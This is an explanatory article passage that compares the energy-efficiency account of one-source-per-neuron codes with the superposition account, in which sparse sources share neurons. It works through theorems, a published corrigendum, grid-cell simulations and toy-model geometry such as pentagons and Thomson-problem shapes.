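# One source per neuron or shared neurons: how neural codes change when sources outnumber neurons

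## Sources, neurons and what it means to share

An artificial neural network passes its input through layers of neurons, units that each output a single number. Researchers have tried to understand both these networks and brains by asking what each neuron responds to. Grid cells in the mammalian entorhinal cortex fire at a regular lattice of positions as an animal moves, and some neurons in image classifiers respond almost only to curves. Other neurons respond to several things with no obvious connection. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons in large language models seem to rarely match one clean concept.

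There are two theories of which kind of neuron a network ends up with. One came out of neuroscience and starts from the energy that neural activity uses. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) gave its first theorems. The other, from Elhage and colleagues, comes from interpretability research, where researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks. It starts from a layer with too few neurons for what it has to represent. Researchers in the two fields use different words for much the same objects.

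### A layer that must report k sources

A *source* is a variable in the data that the network may need to represent, such as the position of an animal, the colour of an object, or whether a sentence mentions a certain person. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) use this term in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, which extends the energy account. Whittington and colleagues use "task factor", and papers on superposition use "feature".

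Researchers choose the sources in a toy problem, but they don't know in advance what the sources are in a trained network. Elhage and colleagues say they have no definition of a source that they are confident in. They consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the third, though they concede that it is slightly circular. The definition determines whether a neuron counts as shared. A neuron that responds to cats and to cars mixes two sources if "cat" and "car" are the sources, but represents only one if "cat plus car" counts as a single source.

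Now picture a layer of n neurons that must report k sources. In a *linear code* the activities are

z = Ms + b,

where s lists the k source values, z lists the n activities, b is a baseline for each neuron, and M is a table of weights with n rows and k columns. Row j says how strongly neuron j depends on each source. Column i gives the direction in which source i pushes the layer's activity. "Linear" describes only this step from sources to activities. The sources themselves can be complicated nonlinear functions of the input.

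The *read-out* is the map back from neurons to sources. It may be linear, multiplying z by a second table of weights W and adding an offset. It may also apply a threshold to the result, typically a ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Interference* is the error in reading out one source that is caused by other active sources.

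A neuron is *mixed* if its row of M has two or more nonzero entries. Neuroscientists call such a neuron "mixed-selective", and interpretability researchers call it "polysemantic". A code is *modular* if it has no mixed neurons, so each neuron depends on at most one source.

If a linear read-out must recover freely varying sources exactly, then W times M must equal the k-by-k identity matrix, which has rank k. M has only n rows, so the rank of the product cannot exceed n. Exact linear read-out therefore needs at least as many neurons as sources. A *shortage* is the case k > n, where there are more sources than neurons.

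The *activity probability* p of a source is the probability that it is nonzero on a given input, and a *sparse* source has a small p. Some sources are very sparse. For example, Elhage and colleagues guess that their own names appear in fewer than one in a million of the tokens (word fragments) a language model processes. The probability q that two given sources are active on the same input is p² if they are independent and both have activity probability p, and it can be much higher or lower otherwise.

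### Which axes count as neurons

"One source per neuron" is a claim about individual coordinates, so it is meaningful only where something distinguishes those coordinates from other possible choices. If we apply any rotation Q to a layer's n-dimensional space, replacing the activities z with Qz and the read-out weights W with WQᵀ, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, the two rotations cancel. Every output stays the same, but each coordinate now carries a new blend of the old ones. Elhage and colleagues give word embeddings and a transformer's residual stream (the running vector to which each block adds its output) as examples of layers where nothing in the architecture rules this out. In such layers, whether a given coordinate encodes a single source depends mostly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

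*Activity energy* is the average squared length of z, the layer's activity vector. Rotating the code changes neither this energy nor the sum of squared weights, so penalizing only these two quantities does not favor a modular code over a rotated one.

A function that acts on each coordinate separately does break the tie. Take the activities (1, −1) and a rotation by 45 degrees. Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which a ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), and rotating that gives (0.71, 0.71). The order matters, so this rotation does not commute with the ReLU. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates a classical lemma that the only invertible linear maps that do are reorderings of the neurons combined with positive rescalings. The lemma does not cover gated layers, which multiply one set of units by another and occur in LLaMA, Mistral,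 Qwen and Gemma, but the symmetries of their hidden units are again reordering and rescaling.

Elhage and colleagues call such a set of special axes a *privileged basis*, and they generally reserve the word "neuron" for an axis of one. A ReLU can create a privileged basis, and so can requiring activities to be nonnegative, since rotating a cloud of nonnegative activities usually pushes part of it below zero. The energy account relies on this second route. Dorrell and colleagues say that nonnegativity creates the preferred basis, and the penalty on activity then favours codes that occupy little of the space. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) adds normalisers, initialisers, regularisers and optimisers to the list, which is a reason not to be too sure that any real layer is free of special directions.

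The special axes need not be the standard ones that a programmer would index. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports an experiment on a small image network with 24 neurons, whose activation function acted along 48 directions that differed from the standard axes. After training, the activations clustered around those 48 directions and showed no such alignment with the standard axes. This suggests that a standard axis is usually worth calling a neuron because programmers apply the activation function along it.

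The nonlinearity also has to affect the network's computation. Elhage and colleagues found that when a toy network with a ReLU on its hidden layer had adjustable baselines, training raised them until every neuron stayed positive and behaved linearly. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) includes a similar condition in a theorem about pairs of networks. Two networks' layers can agree after a linear map without their axes, the individual neurons, matching one for one. The theorem derives this matching from linear agreement across adjacent layers, but only if the task is hard enough and the networks use their nonlinearities.

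Even then, a privileged basis gives sources only an incentive to line up with neurons. They may still not do so.

### Mixed, distributed, superposed

When people say that neurons "share" sources, or that a code is "distributed", they can mean at least three things. Whether a neuron is *mixed* depends on its row of M. *Distributed coding* means that one source uses several neurons, which can be seen in that source's column of M. *Superposition* means that the layer represents more sources than it has dimensions, so the sources' directions have to overlap. Four small codes show that a code can have some of these properties without having all of them.

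| Code | Activities (baselines left out) | Mixed neuron | One source on several neurons | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | z₁ = s₁, z₂ = s₂ | no | no | no |
| Duplicated | z₁ = s₁, z₂ = s₁, z₃ = s₂ | no | yes | no |
| Rotated | z₁ = 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂, z₂ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ | yes | yes | no |
| Opposed | z₁ = s₁ − s₂ | yes | no | yes |

The duplicated code is modular, and it is consistent with the energy account. Whittington and colleagues point out that one can replace a neuron with four copies, each with half the activity and half the read-out weight, without changing the output, the energy of the activities or the energy of the weights. A modular code can therefore use many neurons for one source, as long as no neuron encodes more than one source.

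In the rotated code, both neurons depend on both sources. (Whittington and colleagues use the first neuron's weights to illustrate their proof.) Someone who recorded either neuron alone would correctly call it mixed. Both sources can still be recovered exactly. The combination 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ equals s₁ because the two s₂ terms, −0.48s₂ and +0.48s₂, cancel. Likewise, −0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ equals s₂. The two sources lie at right angles in two dimensions, so they don't interfere with each other. A linear read-out can recover them as well from this code as from the aligned one, and the same holds for a thousand sources rotated among a thousand neurons. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that every neuron in a code can help represent every input without any superposition.

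In the opposed code, by contrast, a single number represents two sources. Suppose both sources lie between 0 and 1 and the neuron's activity z₁ can be negative. Then ReLU(z₁) recovers s₁ whenever s₂ is zero, and ReLU(−z₁) recovers s₂ whenever s₁ is zero. If both sources equal 1, the activity is zero and both read-outs are wrong. The effect of such errors depends on how often both sources are active. If the sources are independent and each is active with probability p = 0.01, this happens on one input in ten thousand.

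Superposition always produces mixed neurons. Each source that the layer represents needs at least one nonzero entry in its column of M, so k sources need at least k nonzero entries, and with fewer than k rows, some row must contain at least two. The converse is false, since the rotated code has mixed neurons without superposition. A mixed neuron is therefore not by itself evidence that a network has fewer neurons than sources, although the two ideas are often discussed together.

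The word "distributed" also covers two different kinds of code. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience in which an animal sees sixteen items, four shapes in four colours. A code with one neuron per item is local. One distributed code uses four shape neurons and four colour neurons, which separates the two independent properties. Another gives each item its own on-off pattern across just four neurons, so it represents more items than there are neurons. Only this second distributed code is related to superposition.

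### Sparse sources and sparsity penalties

The word "sparse" also has two uses. A source's sparsity is a property of the data, so the training method doesn't change it. A *sparsity penalty* is a term that a researcher adds to the training objective. It is usually a constant times the sum of the neurons' absolute activities (an L1 penalty), and the sources do not appear in it.

Two results on sparsity penalties are compatible, though they look contradictory, because they concern different outcomes. Whittington and colleagues trained shallow networks on six independent sources with sparsity penalties of various strengths, and none of the penalties produced one source per neuron. Elhage and colleagues report that an L1 penalty on the hidden layer easily removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. A penalty can end superposition simply by making the network drop its less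 important sources, which is roughly how Elhage and colleagues read their result. The data also differ. Whittington and colleagues used uniformly distributed sources that were in effect always active, while the interesting cases in the toy models have sources that are mostly zero.

Whether an L1 penalty favours mixed or pure neurons depends on how often the sources are active. If two independent sources are each active with probability p, and uniform between −1 and 1 when active, the average penalty is p for the aligned code and about 1.41p − 0.47p² for a code rotated by 45 degrees. When the sources are always active, the rotated code has the lower penalty (0.94 against 1), in agreement with the simulations of Whittington and colleagues. When p is below about 0.88, the aligned code has the lower penalty, and for very sparse sources the rotated code's penalty is about 41 per cent higher.

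ReLUs both silence many neurons and keep all activities nonnegative. Whittington and colleagues attribute the separation of sources to the nonnegativity rather than the silencing.

### Either side of k = n

When k sources are encoded by n neurons and k is at most n, accuracy alone does not determine the best code, because the aligned code and every rotation of it report every source exactly. The energy account adds a second criterion, low energy use. Whittington and colleagues prove that when the sources are independent, the nonnegative linear codes that use the least energy are modular. Their theorem on reconstructing data assumes that the read-out makes no error, which restricts it to cases with enough neurons for the sources. The corresponding theorem of Dorrell and colleagues requires strictly more neurons than sources.

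When sources outnumber neurons (k > n), a linear read-out can no longer recover every source exactly. The network has to lose some accuracy, either by dropping some sources or by packing several together and accepting interference. Elhage and colleagues study this case because they think real networks are in it. A general vision model could use a source for every species of plant and animal and every manufactured object, and a language model could use one for every person ever mentioned in writing. They therefore allow the read-out to make errors, weight each error by the importance of the source, and apply a ReLU to the output. They find that sparse sources come to share dimensions.

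It is harder to tell whether a particular layer is short of neurons than the catalogue of species suggests, because k counts only the sources that must be read out from that layer. Whittington and colleagues stress that their theory requires at least one neuron for each concept that is explicitly read out, and none for the rest. Elhage and colleagues presume that large language models store information about more people than they have neurons. That is plausible, but it concerns everything a model has stored and leaves open how many of those people must be read out from any single layer.

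## The energy account: one source per neuron

A biological neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and every spike uses energy. Whittington and colleagues argue that these two facts explain much of why so many neurons in the brain respond to a single thing. Their main example is grid cells, but they also cite neurons in inferior temporal cortex (a visual area) that each respond to one of the separate properties that generate an image, and neurons in parietal cortex that take part in only one task. Artificial networks often have similar constraints. Dorrell and colleagues note that a ReLU keeps activities nonnegative, and that weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, limits the energy a network uses on its connections.

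Many earlier methods for learning separated representations added a term to the training objective that pushed the learned variables towards independence. Whittington and colleagues claim that the sources separate without such a term, which is part of their argument's appeal.

### Why a mixed neuron costs more

Their Theorem 1 concerns k independent sources, each with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. The code is linear, z = Ms + b, and no neuron's activity may fall below zero. The variances of the neurons must also add up to a fixed positive amount C, since otherwise the code with the least energy would have no activity at all. By the theorem, every code that minimizes activity energy under these conditions is modular.

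The proof begins with a single neuron j. Its average squared activity is its variance plus the square of its mean. The sources average to zero, so the mean is the baseline b_j.

Nonnegativity then sets a floor under the baseline. The sources are independent, so they can all take their most unfavourable values on the same input, and the weighted sum of sources can fall as low as −a(|M_j1| + … + |M_jk|). The baseline has to cancel this:

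b_j ≥ a(|M_j1| + … + |M_jk|).

Any baseline above this floor wastes energy, so the cheapest code sits exactly on it. A neuron that mixes several sources therefore needs the sum of the baselines that those sources would need separately. Energy depends on the square of that sum, and squaring it produces cross terms. Adding up over all neurons gives

energy = (1 + a²/σ²)C + a² × (the sum of |M_ji||M_jl| over all neurons j and all ordered pairs of different sources i and l).

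The first term is the same for every permitted code. The second is never negative and is zero only if no neuron has two nonzero weights, so the lowest-energy codes are modular.

For two sources spread uniformly over [−1, 1], a = 1 and σ² = 1/3. In the aligned code, each neuron has variance 1/3 and baseline 1, so it uses 1.33 units of energy and the pair uses 2.67. In the rotated code from the previous section, with weights 0.8 and 0.6, each neuron still has variance 1/3, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, but its baseline rises to 1.4. Each neuron therefore uses 1/3 + 1.96 = 2.29 units, and the pair uses 4.59, or 72 per cent more than in the aligned code. The cross terms account for the whole difference of 1.92. The pair's energy use is highest, at 4.67, when the rotation is 45 degrees.

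Theorem 1 rules out mixed neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that the layer is useful. A single neuron that encodes one source and carries all the required variance satisfies every condition at the minimum energy, even if the code leaves out the other sources.

### Requiring a read-out

Theorem 2 closes the loophole by requiring a linear read-out of the layer, Wz plus an offset, to reproduce the network's input exactly. That input is now x = Ds, a mixture of the sources set by a matrix D, rather than the sources themselves. The theorem also fixes the sum of squared read-out weights at some value K. Without that condition there would be no lowest-energy code, because the network could keep lowering its energy by repeatedly halving every activity and doubling every read-out weight.

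Whittington and colleagues also assume that the columns of D are orthogonal and equally long. Under these assumptions, they prove that every minimum-energy code is modular and represents every source.

The proof reuses the energy formula and adds a bound on the total variance, which is no longer fixed in advance. Exact read-out means that WM = D. With a limited budget of read-out weight, M cannot be too small, and the most economical choice gives every source a column of the same length, with all the columns at right angles. This puts the energy at no less than

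(σ² + a²)k²d²/K + the same cross terms as before,

where d is the length of each column of D. A modular code can meet both demands at once. If no row of M has two nonzero entries, then its columns are automatically at right angles and the cross terms vanish. A mixed code can satisfy the demand on the columns, as any rotation does, but it still pays for the cross terms.

The result is stronger than it first appears because the network receives only blended data, with no labels identifying the individual sources. Even so, the lowest-energy way to reproduce that data assigns the sources to separate neurons.

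### Sources that overlap in the data

It is a strong assumption that the columns of D are orthogonal. Whittington and colleagues showed that a random D nearly satisfies it when the data have many dimensions and there are few sources. For other cases, they conjectured that a small enough penalty on the weights would favour modular codes whatever the form of D.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, replaced the conjecture with an exact condition. Their network reproduces the data perfectly while minimising the sum of activity energy and λ times the squared weights into and out of the layer. They rewrite the problem in terms of the dot products between the layer's activity vectors for every pair of inputs. This makes it convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. They can therefore write down the best modular code and check whether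 a small amount of mixing would lower this sum.

The resulting condition compares two shapes. The first, the data shape, is the smallest convex shape that contains all the data points when the sources are plotted centred on their means. The second is an ellipse (an ellipsoid for more than two sources) calculated from the ranges and covariances of the sources and the angles between the columns of D. Every optimal code is modular if and only if the data shape encloses the ellipse and touches it only at points where the ellipse reaches furthest along one of the source axes. For two independent uniform sources and perpendicular columns, the data fill a square and the ellipse is a circle that just touches its four sides, so the condition holds.

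Tilting the columns towards each other distorts the circle. Suppose the two columns have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is c. For the two uniform sources and a very small λ, the condition implies that the code stays modular when c is between −3/4 and 3/4 and mixes outside that range.

The threshold comes from comparing the energy that one extra mixed neuron adds with the energy it saves. With small weights w₁ and w₂ of the same sign, the neuron adds (4/3)(w₁² + w₂²) + 2w₁w₂ to the activity energy. It also reduces the read-out weight on the other neurons, which saves (4/3)(w₁² + w₂² + 2cw₁w₂). The saving is larger once c exceeds 3/4, because the two sources' columns are then nearly parallel and a neuron that encodes the sum of the sources can contribute to both. A larger λ further narrows the range of modular codes.

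So the conjecture fails for sources that look sufficiently alike in the data. The weight penalty matters even when it is made small, because the network then shrinks its activities and enlarges its weights until the two penalties balance again. Overlap can also separate sources. In one simulation by Dorrell and colleagues, tilting the columns by the right amount separated two dependent sources that would have shared neurons if the columns had been perpendicular.

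The same paper replaces the requirement of perfect reconstruction with a penalty on squared error. A similar ellipse determines whether the code is modular, but its shape now depends on how heavily the network is regularised. On one dataset, a lightly regularised network learned a modular code, while a more heavily regularised one mixed the sources.

### Networks trained under the constraints

Whittington and colleagues tested their account on a series of networks, starting with one close to the setting of the theorems. They took the six independent sources from their sparsity tests, mixed them with a random rotation, and trained a linear network with one hidden layer of 188 neurons to produce six random linear combinations of the sources. The training objective penalised negative activities, squared activities and squared weights.

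To score the result, they measured how much information each active neuron carried about each source, then took the share about its main source. This score doesn't penalise a code for using several neurons per source. With all three penalties, each neuron specialised in one source. Removing any one penalty, or all three, left neurons that mixed sources.

The proof suggests why each penalty matters. If activities can be negative, no neuron needs a baseline and all rotations incur the same penalty. Without a penalty on activity, a large baseline does not increase the loss. Without a penalty on weights, the network can shrink its activities towards zero and compensate with larger read-out weights. The experiment goes a little beyond Theorem 2, because the columns of a random 6-by-6 target matrix are usually far from perpendicular.

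In deeper networks with five hidden layers of ReLUs and the same data, every layer became modular. But when Whittington and colleagues cubed each input value, so that the network had to undo a nonlinear distortion, the early layers mixed the sources and only the later ones separated them. They propose that the sources separate once a layer can be a linear function of them, which the early layers cannot yet be. They present this as a conjecture for all but the last hidden layer.

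The same pattern appeared without supervision in autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. The data had 50 dimensions and came from six sources, and the compressed layer had ten neurons. A linear autoencoder separated the sources when they were mixed linearly, and a deep one did so when a small random network had mixed them. Both succeeded only when all the constraints were applied together.

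The most demanding test used Shapes3D, a standard set of computer-generated images with six underlying factors. Whittington and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, whose compressed layer is noisy and whose training objective already limits activity. They added a ReLU to keep the average activities nonnegative and penalised the decoder's weights. They used the benchmark's usual score, which is stricter than their own because it is high only if a single neuron represents each factor. The score rose with stronger weight penalties and was generally higher than that of any β-VAE they trained. The β-VAE is a common baseline that pushes the compressed variables towards independence, and adding only a ReLU to it also raised its score.

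These models also reconstructed the images well, which matters because a model can get a high score by discarding factors. On a second dataset, dSprites, the β-VAEs with the best scores had discarded factors and reconstructed the images poorly.

### Grid cells and object-vector cells

The neuroscience experiment tests whether the same constraints produce recognisable cell types. Besides grid cells, rodents have *object-vector cells*, which fire when the animal is at a certain distance and direction from an object. The two populations don't overlap. Whittington and colleagues propose that they are separate because an animal's position in the room and its position relative to objects vary independently whenever objects move.

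Each world was a square of 256 locations with up to eight objects in random places. For every location, the model had to learn an activity pattern from which a linear read-out could predict the location, whether an object was there, and which moves led towards the nearest object. Applying a fixed matrix for a move, such as "one step north", to the pattern at one location also had to give the pattern at the next.

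With a ReLU, the trained neurons fell into two groups. One group kept the same lattice-like firing pattern in every world, regardless of the objects, as grid cells do. The other fired at set positions around the objects and did not fire in worlds without any. Without the ReLU, there was only one group, whose neurons had many shapeless firing peaks.

Whittington and colleagues then trained the model on a single world in which the objects never moved, so location alone predicted where the objects were. The lattices warped towards the objects. Recordings from real animals conflict on a similar effect. Boccara and colleagues (2019) found that grid cells warped towards rewards, but Butler and colleagues (2019) did not. Whittington and colleagues attributed the difference to whether rewards were independent of position.

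That explanation needed revision because, as Dorrell and colleagues pointed out in their 2024 paper, position and reward were not independent in either experiment. Butler's animals also had places where rewards were much more likely. But Butler's design still allowed every combination of place and reward, and the later theory shows that this weaker condition can be enough for a modular code.

### An error in the second theorem

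The published 2023 version of Theorem 2 was false as stated. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found a mistake in the proof, and the current version of the paper includes a corrigendum by Whittington and colleagues. The original theorem assumed a linear read-out but did not assume that the neurons' activities are a linear function of the sources. The proof did not account for the possibility that a layer contains activity that does not affect the read-out and varies nonlinearly with the sources.

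Such activity can replace a baseline and use less energy. The corrigendum gives an example with two sources uniform on [−1, 1] and four neurons. Let u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, a 45-degree rotation. One neuron's activity equals u when u is positive and zero otherwise. A second neuron's activity equals −u when u is negative and zero otherwise, and the other two neurons encode v in the same way. Subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's recovers u exactly. All four neurons are mixed, none needs a baseline, and the total energy is E[u² + v²] = 2/3. The best linear code with the same read-out budget uses twice as much energy, 4/3.

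The corrigendum also proves that no nonnegative code with that budget can do better than 2/3. The mixed code reaches this bound, and so does a modular code that leaves out the rotation and splits s₁ and s₂ themselves into positive and negative parts.

| Code (four neurons, equal read-out budget) | Activities | Modular | Activity energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, unrotated | (1 ± s₁)/2, (1 ± s₂)/2 | yes | 1.33 |
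| Linear, rotated | (√2 ± u)/2, (√2 ± v)/2 | no | 2.33 |
| Thresholded, unrotated | ReLU(±s₁), ReLU(±s₂) | yes | 0.67 |
| Thresholded, rotated | ReLU(±u), ReLU(±v) | no | 0.67 |

Rotation raises the energy of the linear code by 75 per cent but doesn't change the energy of the thresholded code. The squares of a number's positive and negative parts add up to the square of the number, so the energy of the thresholded code is the squared length of the source vector, which stays the same under rotation. The same holds for any number of sources, given two neurons for each. The counterexample therefore shows that when neurons can use thresholds in this way, energy may favour neither mixing nor one source per neuron.

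The corrected theorem holds with the added assumption of linearity, which Theorem 1 already included. The trained linear networks satisfy the corrected assumptions, but the deep ReLU networks are harder to explain. They had at least 180 neurons per layer for six sources, more than enough for thresholded pairs, and energy alone would not have prevented them from rotating those pairs, yet they still separated the sources. Whittington and colleagues now describe their evidence for nonlinear codes as empirical.

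A theorem in *Convex Efficient Coding* limits how arbitrary single neurons can be, though it doesn't break this tie. Dorrell and colleagues show that if the neurons' responses differ enough from one another, any rotation of the layer other than a reordering makes some activity negative. Every code with the same dot products between its activity vectors must then contain the same neurons. They apply this to grid cells, which come in groups with different lattice spacings, and find that two groups can blend only if one lattice frequency is close to a whole-number multiple of the other. The theorem doesn't apply to the two thresholded codes in the table because their dot products differ. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activity vectors have a dot product of 0 in the unrotated code and 0.5 in the rotated one.

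### When a source needs two neurons

The thresholded codes split each variable between two neurons, one for each direction. The retina has a similar split, with ON cells responding to increases in light and OFF cells to decreases. Many cortical neurons have no opposite partner. Sterling and Laughlin conjectured in 2015 that sparsity explains the difference, and Dorrell and colleagues derived the exact level of sparsity at which the split stops saving energy.

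They consider one source, a linear read-out with an offset, and nonnegative activities that may depend on the source in any way. The cost is activity energy plus a penalty on the read-out weights. Suppose the source is never negative and is often exactly zero. The simplest code is a single ON neuron whose activity is proportional to the source. One could raise its threshold slightly, which lowers its activity whenever the source is present, but then a second, OFF neuron has to fire whenever the source is zero. If the source is usually zero, that second neuron is almost always active. Comparing the two effects shows that the single neuron is cheaper when

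P(s = 0) > (mean of s)² / (mean of s²).

For a source that is active with probability p, and uniform between 0 and 1 when active, the right-hand side is 3p/4. A single ON neuron is therefore best when p is below 4/7 (about 57 per cent), and an ON–OFF pair is better for denser sources. In simulations, Dorrell and colleagues made a source gradually sparser, and the OFF neuron's range shrank to zero at the predicted threshold.

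This affects the tie between modular and mixed codes, which relied on splitting. Take two independent sources of this kind with a very small p. The modular code needs one ON neuron for each and no baseline. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the sum u is still never negative and needs one neuron, but the difference v can have either sign and needs two. With the best scaling for each neuron, the combined total for activity and read-out weights is about 21 per cent higher in the rotated code. So when sources are sparse and there are neurons to spare, the modular code is more efficient than this rotation, even with thresholding.

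## The superposition account: sparse sources share neurons

Now suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons for 10,000 independent sources. It could give 1,000 of the sources a neuron each and leave out the rest. But if each source is active on one input in a thousand, a typical input has about ten active sources, and on average only one of them has a neuron. The other nine are not represented, while about 999 neurons sit idle. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can do better by letting sources share neurons, since sparse sources rarely interfere.

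### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is the list of k source values, so nobody has to guess what the sources are. Each source is independently zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A linear layer compresses the k values into n numbers, z = Ms, with n smaller than k. The read-out applies the same weights in reverse, adds an offset c_i for each source and passes the result through a ReLU:

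ŝ = ReLU(MᵀMs + c).

Training minimises the squared error of each source, weighted by its importance I_i:

loss = the average of I₁(s₁ − ŝ₁)² + … + I_k(s_k − ŝ_k)².

Importance stands for how much a source would help with a real network's task. Because both steps use M, each source has a single direction in the layer, its column M_i.

The compressed layer has no activation function, so its coordinates are not neurons in the sense of the first section. This version of the model can therefore show that sources share dimensions, but not that they share neurons.

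The ReLU at the output turns out to be essential. Without it, and with uncorrelated sources scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is

the sum over i of I_i(1 − |M_i|²)² + the sum over i ≠ j of I_j(M_i·M_j)².

The first sum measures the benefit of representing a source. It contributes I_i if source i has no direction and nothing if its column has length 1. The second sum measures interference, which is zero only when the columns are at right angles. In this linear network, representing more than n sources always adds at least as much interference as benefit. The best solution keeps the n most important sources and drops the others.

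To see what the ReLU changes, it helps to sort the inputs by how many sources are active. With five sources and p = 0.1, no source is active on 59 per cent of inputs, exactly one on 33 per cent, and two or more on only 8 per cent. Take an input on which source i alone is active, with value 1. The read-out for another source j should be zero, and its error is

I_j ReLU(M_i·M_j + c_j)².

If the two columns point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative, the ReLU returns zero, and there is no error. A slightly positive dot product also causes no error if the offset is negative enough to cancel it. So on inputs with one active source, much of the interference that rules out sharing in a linear network adds nothing to the loss. The sparser the sources, the more these inputs dominate the loss.

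### Two sources in one dimension

The smallest example has two equally important sources and one dimension. Each source equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

One option is to give the dimension to the first source and drop the second. The read-out's best estimate of the dropped source is then always its average, p, so the expected squared error is the source's variance, p(1 − p).

The other option is to place the sources in opposite directions, as in the opposed code from the first section, where z = s₁ − s₂ and the read-outs are ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). This code fails only when both sources are active, which happens with probability p². Both read-outs are then wrong by 1, for a total error of 2, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing has the lower expected error when 2p² < p(1 − p), or p < 1/3.

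This comparison slightly favours dropping, because it includes an offset for the dropped source but none for the shared code. A value of z = 0 can mean that both sources are absent or that both are present, and an offset lets the read-outs give a value between 0 and 1 for both cases. Reducing the weights to compensate for the offset keeps the read-outs correct when only one source is active. With the best offset, the error of the shared code falls to 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is less than p(1 − p) for every p below 1/2.

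| Activity probability p | Drop one source | Opposite directions | Opposite directions, best offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The exact threshold matters less than how fast the losses from dropping a source and from sharing a neuron fall as p decreases. Halving p roughly halves the loss from dropping a sparse source but quarters the loss from sharing. At p = 0.01, dropping one of the two sources causes about fifty times as much loss as letting them share a neuron.

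The threshold also depends on what values the sources take. If an active source's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as in the experiments, two active sources cancel only partly, and the stronger one still shows, reduced by the weaker. Without an offset for the shared code, sharing then beats dropping when p is below 4/7.

Sharing is less favourable when the sources differ in importance. Suppose the first source has importance 1 and the second has importance I, less than 1. Dropping the second now gives an expected loss of only I·p(1 − p), while sharing gives (1 + I)p² because it also causes errors in the first source. In the binary case without an offset, sharing gives the lower loss when p is below I/(1 + 2I). A source one-tenth as important as its partner would have to be active on fewer than about 8 per cent of inputs for sharing to be better.

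Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off for their uniform sources by varying the importance of the second source from 0.1 to 10 and the activity probability from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each point. The resulting diagram has three regions, in which the network drops the second source, shares the dimension, or gives the whole dimension to the second source. The boundaries are sharp because each arrangement has its own calculated loss curve, and the best arrangement switches abruptly where two curves cross.

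Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly, without the offsets, and published his result as a comment on the paper. He found that some of the transitions are gradual. He also found another solution when both sources are important and often active, in which the two sources point in the same direction and each read-out is close to their average. In the binary example, this code has a loss of p(1 − p), the same as dropping a source whose read-out has an offset.

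### Pairs, pentagons and fractions of a dimension

With more sources, more arrangements become possible. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions and five sources of decreasing importance. When the sources were always active, the networks represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At p = 0.2, the networks represented four sources, in two pairs of opposite directions, and dropped the least important. At p = 0.1, they represented all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

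The pentagon shows how the offset works. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active source raises its two neighbours' read-outs by 0.31 times its own value (0.31 is the cosine of 72 degrees). It makes the read-outs of the two sources on the far side negative, and the ReLU sets these to zero. An offset of −0.45, with columns lengthened to a squared length of 1.45, would exactly cancel the increase in the neighbours' read-outs when the active source has value 1. That source would then be read as 1 and its neighbours as 0. But a source with value 0.5 would be read as only 0.28, because the offset subtracts the same amount from weak signals as from strong ones. The trained networks settled on a slight negative offset and somewhat longer columns.

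If the sources were binary and never active together, the same method would work for any number of directions around the circle. Elhage and colleagues note that a network can tolerate extreme superposition if it only needs to represent one item at a time.

Larger networks behaved similarly. With 20 sources in 5 dimensions, the less important sources started sharing first, and the most important ones did so only as p fell further. The pattern was essentially the same with 80 sources in 20 dimensions.

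To measure how much room a source gets, Elhage and colleagues define its *dimensionality* as

D_i = |M_i|⁴ / the sum over all j of (M_i·M_j)².

The sum includes j = i, so a source at right angles to all the others has D_i = 1. D_i is 1/2 for each source in an opposite pair of equal length, 2/5 for each source in a regular pentagon, and 0 for a dropped source.

They then trained networks with 400 equally important sources and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The average share of a dimension per source stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, rather than shrinking smoothly as the sources became sparser, because the networks kept arranging sources in opposite pairs. The shares of individual sources clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 (four sources forming a tetrahedron in three dimensions), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2, 2/5, and 3/8 (eight sources in three dimensions). Some of these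 shapes solve the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. Separate shapes lie at right angles to one another, so a source interferes only with the few others in its own shape.

This geometry can also appear when the sources differ. Elhage and colleagues started from a regular pentagon with p = 0.05 and made one source rarer. The other four directions moved closer to that source's direction, and when the source was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement switched to two opposite pairs that left it out. They caution that the geometry may be partly specific to their toy model. The basic results are better supported, since researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced many of them with their own code.

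### Why sparse signals survive compression

A layer with fewer dimensions than sources (n < k) can't give every possible input its own activity pattern. M always maps some nonzero differences between inputs to zero, and two inputs separated by such a difference produce the same pattern.

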